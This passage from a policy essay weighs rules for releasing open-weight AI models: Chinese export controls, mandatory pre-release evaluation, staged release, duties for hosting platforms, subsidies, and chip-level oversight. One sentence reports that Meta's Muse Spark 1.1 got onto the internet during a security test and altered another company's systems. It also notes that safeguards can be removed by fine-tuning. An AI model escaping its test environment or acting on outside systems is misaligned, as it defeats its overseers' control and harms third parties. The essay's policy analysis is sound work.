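In October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, partly to prevent misuse. The draft leaves out technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simpler licensing for other open-source exports, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. Because those other exports would still need a licence, officials might be able to prevent misuse by stopping a new model's release abroad. But they could use the same power to protect Chinese companies' technical lead, and nothing in AsiaOne's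 account suggests that a developer would have to pass a safety test.

China's main rules on generative AI, issued in 2023, apply to services offered to the public. They place duties on whoever runs a service and seem to leave out developers who only publish weights. The *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, non-binding guidance that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in 2025, addresses open models more directly. It warns that defects in an open model can spread to products built on it, and that criminals can use such a model to train a malicious one.

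### Proposals for release rules

MacCarthy wants mandatory evaluation before release for both open and closed models, and cites Meta as an example. Its closed Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta then planned to publish the weights of version 1.2, a release that the American exemption would apparently excuse from review.

MacCarthy answers the common objection that testing safeguards is pointless if anyone can remove them. People can also remove safeguards from closed models by fine-tuning, MacCarthy argues, and that is no reason to leave safeguards out. This argument is convincing for accidents like Meta's, because most users never tamper with a model. Guarding against deliberate misuse would also require testing how well the safeguards withstand tampering.

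Another objection, made in The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*, is that compulsory reviews favour large companies that can afford them. The White House's voluntary review has a similar problem. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Limiting reviews to the most capable models would spare most small developers, and anyone who can train such a model can probably afford the few hundred thousand dollars that Brundage and colleagues estimated for a basic audit.

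Under staged release, a developer offers a model to selected users first and publishes the weights later. The 30 days in the American order would have been long enough for CAISI to assess GLM-5.2. The main objection is that a delay achieves nothing unless somebody can extend it when the results are bad. Early users who can access the model only through a service also can't test how it behaves after someone fine-tunes the weights.

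Duties for hosting platforms would make it harder to find a model that had failed its evaluation. MacCarthy points out that most people get models from sites such as Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which are subject to American law. MacCarthy argues that driving dangerous models underground would put off ordinary users. Critics usually object that copies spread within minutes and criminals will find them elsewhere, which MacCarthy compares to the argument against gun control. Cloud companies would have more influence over the largest models, which few people can run at home, than over image generators that work on a laptop. American law would not reach foreign hosts without an international agreement, and MacCarthy thinks the United States could press China for one by making safety compliance a condition of selling in the American market.

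Some proposals reward developers for meeting safety conditions. In the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026), Gupta, Fuller and Speer suggest protecting leading companies from antitrust law when they cooperate on security. In return, the companies would regularly publish capable open-weight models that had passed an independent risk evaluation. This would add outside evaluation without a general licensing system, but a promised release schedule could pressure evaluators to approve models on time. Companies that didn't want the legal protection could also ignore the conditions.

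*US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) proposes that the government promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models meet set standards of safety and performance. Businesses might well choose a safer model of similar quality, but a criminal could still download a less safe one. The government also can't yet require safeguards that reliably survive tampering, because nobody has them.

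### Whether restriction moves use out of sight

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restricting open models "without governed alternatives" could reduce oversight. Many countries can't train advanced models, so their institutions would have to depend on foreign services or turn to informal copies and suppliers outside Western regulation. Gomes expects that subsidised access to monitored cloud services would keep more people visible to auditors, although determined evaders would still leave.

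The evidence is mostly indirect. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million in Nvidia chips in 2024 and 2025. The case shows that people evade export controls on hardware, but not how much trade the controls prevented. Model weights are also far easier to copy than chips. In a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the research firm Gartner, 69% knew or suspected that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. Those employees were breaking company rules, and such tools include closed services whose providers keep records. Gomes also cites the growth of Hugging Face, but open release was legal during that growth, so restriction can't have caused it.

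Civitai's ban on models of real people is closer to what Gomes describes, since users moved many of those models to Hugging Face. Even in this case, nobody measured whether total use fell. A restriction could displace some users and still reduce harm if enough others stopped using the models.

A ban's effect on oversight also depends on how people run open models now. Someone who runs a model on a private computer isn't monitored, so switching to a monitored service would increase oversight. A business that rents an open model from an American cloud company would become harder to oversee if it moved to an unregulated host abroad. Gomes makes a plausible case that a ban could cause such moves, but doesn't show that the loss of oversight would outweigh the gain from people switching to monitored services.

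Gomes proposes building oversight into computer chips instead. Chips would keep a signed record of large training runs, report regularly to an authority, and tie the most capable models to approved machines. Older chips would remain outside these rules for years. Tying models to approved machines is also hard to reconcile with letting anyone download and copy a model. And because the records would cover only training runs above a certain size, they would miss fine-tuning on ten examples, which Gomes criticises European law for overlooking.
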